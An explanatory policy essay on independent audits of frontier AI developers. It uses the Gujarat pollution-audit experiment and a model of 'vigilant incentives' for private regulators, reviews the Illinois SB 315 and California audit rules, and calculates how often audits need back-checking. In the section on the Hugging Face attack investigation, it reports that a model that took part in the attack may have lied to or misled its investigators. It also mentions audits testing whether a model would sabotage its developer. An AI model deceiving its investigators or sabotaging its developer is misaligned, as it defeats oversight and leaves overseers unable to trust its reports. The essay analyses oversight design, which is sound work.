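Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

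Duflo and colleagues concluded that the auditors had fabricated data. A made-up reading just under the limit attracts less attention than a very clean one, and an official who saw only one report would have had no reason to doubt it.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't be the only reason for the improvement.

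Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap came from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. More accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result would probably bring a heavy penalty. An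 AI regulator that does not act on honest audits should expect little improvement in safety.

The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when the bonus began, which suggests that pay for accuracy helped. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Late in the experiment, audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if a college had recently back-checked one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised.

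The parts probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, the threat of back-checks would have to outweigh the business an auditor gains by being lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. If fees rose without monitoring, auditors could keep the extra money or return some of it to their clients. A legislature that copied only one part shouldn't expect an 80% reduction in false reports.

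### What may not carry over to AI

Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample each year, but only a few organisations can audit a frontier AI developer in depth. If there were three, and two were ruled out because they already had contracts with the developer, a random draw could only select the third.

Auditors also need time to learn how an AI developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that, where learning a client's business is expensive, authorities might assign auditors for longer than a year. A three-year assignment would save a lot of repeated work at an AI company but would also give auditors and the company's staff time to become friends.

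A market with few auditors could have one advantage, because a large, well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal than one of 40 small firms. Duflo and colleagues accept this but think recent American history shows that even very concentrated audit markets need oversight.

The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI audits may be what back-checkers can measure. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same outlets and with the same technology. If an AI auditor reports that a model succeeded in 2% of hacking attempts, a back-checker can repeat the test. But two careful auditors might honestly disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer. If a regulator tied all of an auditor's pay to agreement with a back-check, the auditor might avoid difficult judgements and concentrate on tests that are easy to repeat. The regulator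 could limit this by basing bonuses only on scores and counts.

Government testing bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are the obvious candidates to do the back-checks, as long as they don't also audit the same developers. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might start to collude over a period longer than their two-year study.

### Paying auditors to stay alert

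*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how governments should pay private regulators of AI. In its model, governments license these regulators and every AI company must use one. The regulators have more power than ordinary auditors because they can force an unsafe company to slow down.

Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good evaluation methods. Only a good regulator has any chance of catching an unsafe company. The companies see how good their regulator is and then decide whether to skip safety work, which would get them to market faster but risk a disaster.

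Bova and colleagues argue that it would be self-defeating for a government to pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, because a good regulator would keep its clients safe, catch nobody and earn nothing. Reviews lapse in the inspection game in a similar way.

They recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator except those it finds have missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected, so a good regulator still gets paid when its clients are safe. Gujarat's second-year pay scheme similarly paid every auditor, but paid less to those whose readings differed most from the back-checks.

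The payment has to be large enough, and the government has to find the misses. In the model, a poor regulator breaks even without government money, and a good one loses 1. Suppose the government pays g per company and has a chance x of discovering a miss. A good regulator earns g − 1. A poor one, whose clients all cut corners, earns g(1 − x) on average. Good methods therefore pay better when

g·x > 1.

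If the government discovers half of all misses, g has to be more than 2, and if it discovers one in ten, more than 10. A flat payment with no checks (x = 0) never works, however large it is.

Vigilant incentives improve safety only when companies would cut corners under a poor regulator but not under a good one. If even good regulators rarely catch anyone, companies will still cut corners. If companies would be safe without regulation, the government pays for good methods it doesn't need. When the risk is low and the gain from speed is high, strict regulators also slow down useful work. Bova and colleagues therefore advise against very generous payments unless an accident would do great harm to outsiders.

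This is a theoretical result about 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copy the most successful strategies, which is very different from a market with a few of each. In the model, the companies also know exactly how much effort their regulator makes. Real developers might not, although one that has had auditors in its offices for months could probably make a good guess.

### What the new laws require

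Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits only of large developers and uses the same size thresholds as California's SB 53. These developers must be audited every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

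Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the audit's results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the Act doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor after a critical report, so an auditor that wants to keep its client still has a reason to be lenient.

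The auditor mostly decides how deep the audit goes. The auditor must judge whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The rules also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has good grounds to check whether a report is true. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published.

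However, the Act sets no minimum number of hours and doesn't say the auditor must re-run a test or open a log. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but Anthropic has acknowledged that there are no agreed standards for evaluators' access and reporting. One auditor might therefore work at roughly AAL-1 depth and another at AAL-2, and both could say they had complied. Readers will have some way to tell the two audits apart, because each auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed.

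Illinois officials have no specific duty to check the auditor's work, although the Act requires them to review reports of critical safety incidents, as in California and New York. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the same version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act's fines, which have the same limits as New York's, apply to developers. It sets no fine for an auditor that signs a false report, although other laws might.

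| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| How pay relates to results | Plants could pay for a favourable report | Flat fee, then a bonus for accuracy | The fee can't depend on the results |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody has a specific duty to |

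Illinois's rules are closer to Gujarat's old rules than to those in the experiment. Banning result-based fees is an improvement, but a developer could still punish an honest auditor by not hiring it again, as plants in Gujarat could. The state could fix some of this without a new tax, because large developers have to pay the cost of administering the Act, which would include back-checks if the agency decided they were part of administration.

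California has begun by deciding who may be an auditor. SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028 (TNW, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). A State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill described these organisations as auditors with demonstrated expertise, who would check whether an AI system complied with state law or would follow an advanced safety standard. CIO Dive reports that another bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

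Certification can keep out incompetent auditors, and registration makes it easier to find out who did a bad audit. But certification didn't prevent bad audits in Gujarat. If developers can choose and pay any organisation on California's list, the most lenient ones will attract the clients with the most to hide. The safety standard could help by specifying what evidence an audit must examine. TNW points out that California's new framework doesn't settle who pays for the computing.

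The White House accord of September 2026 is an even weaker check on auditors because it is voluntary. It can't force a company to accept an auditor it didn't choose or to let officials repeat the auditor's work. Illinois lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if that document requires independent audits, so the accord doesn't seem to qualify.

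### Who paid for the Hugging Face investigation

According to TNW, METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators read the records mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. They said they couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them or deliberately misled them.

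The payment is less worrying than an ordinary audit fee in one respect. It came as credits for OpenAI's models, which can't be used to pay salaries, so the investigators had less to gain from pleasing the company. They were also open about the weaknesses of their work. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called it a "slop-vestigation" because AI had done so much of the reading.

But the credits created another problem. Free access to a company's models gives investigators a strong reason to use them, even when investigating that company. The investigation also took six days instead of the planned two. When work overruns like this, an investigator that relies on donated credits may have to ask the company for more just as the findings become embarrassing. There is no sign that OpenAI used this as leverage, but a less cooperative company could.

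A central fund could have paid for the computing and let the investigators choose the model. Otherwise, the investigators could have had a competitor's model reread a random 5% of the records. At the same price per record, this would have cost about $20,000, and large differences between the two readings would have shown where people needed to look.

More computing power wouldn't fix the shortage of people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told reporters that the field was using flawed tools "to supplement completely inadequate human time". Private auditing moves the cost of auditors out of the government's budget, but somebody still has to train them.

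### Back-checking one audit in ten

If a state back-checks a random 10% of audits, and each back-check exposes a false pass 80% of the time, an auditor that knowingly passes a false safety report has an 8% chance of exposure. Suppose the auditor would lose that client if it reported honestly, and all its clients if it were exposed.

If the auditor has n equally valuable clients, honesty leaves it with n − 1. A false pass leaves it with n clients 92% of the time and none 8% of the time, or 0.92n on average. Honesty is at least as profitable when

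n − 1 ≥ 0.92n,

which means that the auditor needs at least 13 clients. Even an auditor that worked for all eight of the leading developers would gain by passing a false report.

| Share of audits back-checked | Clients needed for honesty to pay if a back-check exposes 80% of false passes | Clients needed if it exposes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 34 |
| 20% | 7 | 17 |
| 50% | 3 | 7 |
| 100% | 2 | 4 |

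The last column might apply if back-checkers only read the auditor's report. To do better, they would need the auditor's working papers and access to the developer's logs. Illinois lets developers forbid auditors from copying material or taking notes, so a back-checker there might have to start the review from the beginning.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a developer that keeps submitting false reports needs a false pass every year. An 8% annual chance of exposure becomes about 34% over five years. Auditors also have staff who might talk, and some auditors are honest regardless of the consequences. But a state may be unwilling to ban one of only three competent auditors, since developers would have trouble replacing it, so auditors might take a large fine or a one-year suspension more seriously than the threat of a permanent ban.

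Stopping developers from choosing their auditors helps much more. Auditors then don't lose a client by reporting honestly, and apart from bribes, their main temptation is to do less work. If a careless audit saved $200,000, an 8% chance of exposure would deter it as long as exposure cost the auditor more than $2.5 million. An auditor with several million-dollar contracts could easily lose that much. A rate of 10% is therefore reasonable when the state assigns auditors, but far too low when developers choose them.

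Even with assigned auditors, back-checking 10% of eight audits a year would mean fewer than one back-check a year on average, so the state would take a long time to learn which auditors were careless. It could start with two or three back-checks a year and do fewer once it had some results.

### Public or private auditors

A public auditor doesn't depend on a developer for its income, and a legislature can give it the power to demand evidence. Public auditors can also examine classified weapons information that a private firm might not be allowed to see. These are strong arguments for having officials audit the most dangerous models.

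But public auditors have problems too. They depend on annual budgets, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not want to hear bad news. Gujarat's court turned to private auditors because public inspections seemed to be failing. Duflo and colleagues note that a regulator's own staff may also have weak incentives to report accurately.

Bova and colleagues use a model to compare private regulators with direct government regulation. They find that when nobody knows how large the risk is, private regulators do much better at reducing it without holding back safe companies. Competition may also lead private regulators to develop better tests. But Bova and colleagues regard private regulators as a complement to government expertise, because vigilant incentives don't work unless the government can discover what the private regulators missed.

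The scientific panel set up under the EU's AI Act is a public body that could respond to a suspiciously generous audit. According to TNW, the panel can issue an alert about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, which activates the European Commission's powers to investigate. A third of its members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. However, the members may not have time to repeat an audit.

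Private audits with public back-checks are probably the most practical arrangement for now. An office that reviewed eight developers itself at 350 hours each would need 2,800 hours a year. It would need 1,050 if private auditors did those reviews and the office repeated three of them in full. The developers would pay into a common fund, and the office would draw each developer's auditor from those without a conflict of interest.

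Developers will object to letting in an auditor they didn't choose, sometimes with good reason, such as when the auditor's staff recently worked for a competitor. The office could let each developer reject one auditor without explanation and require evidence of a conflict for any further rejection. With only three or four qualified auditors, even one unexplained rejection gives a developer considerable influence over the draw, so the office should take this option away from any developer that always uses it to avoid the strictest auditor.
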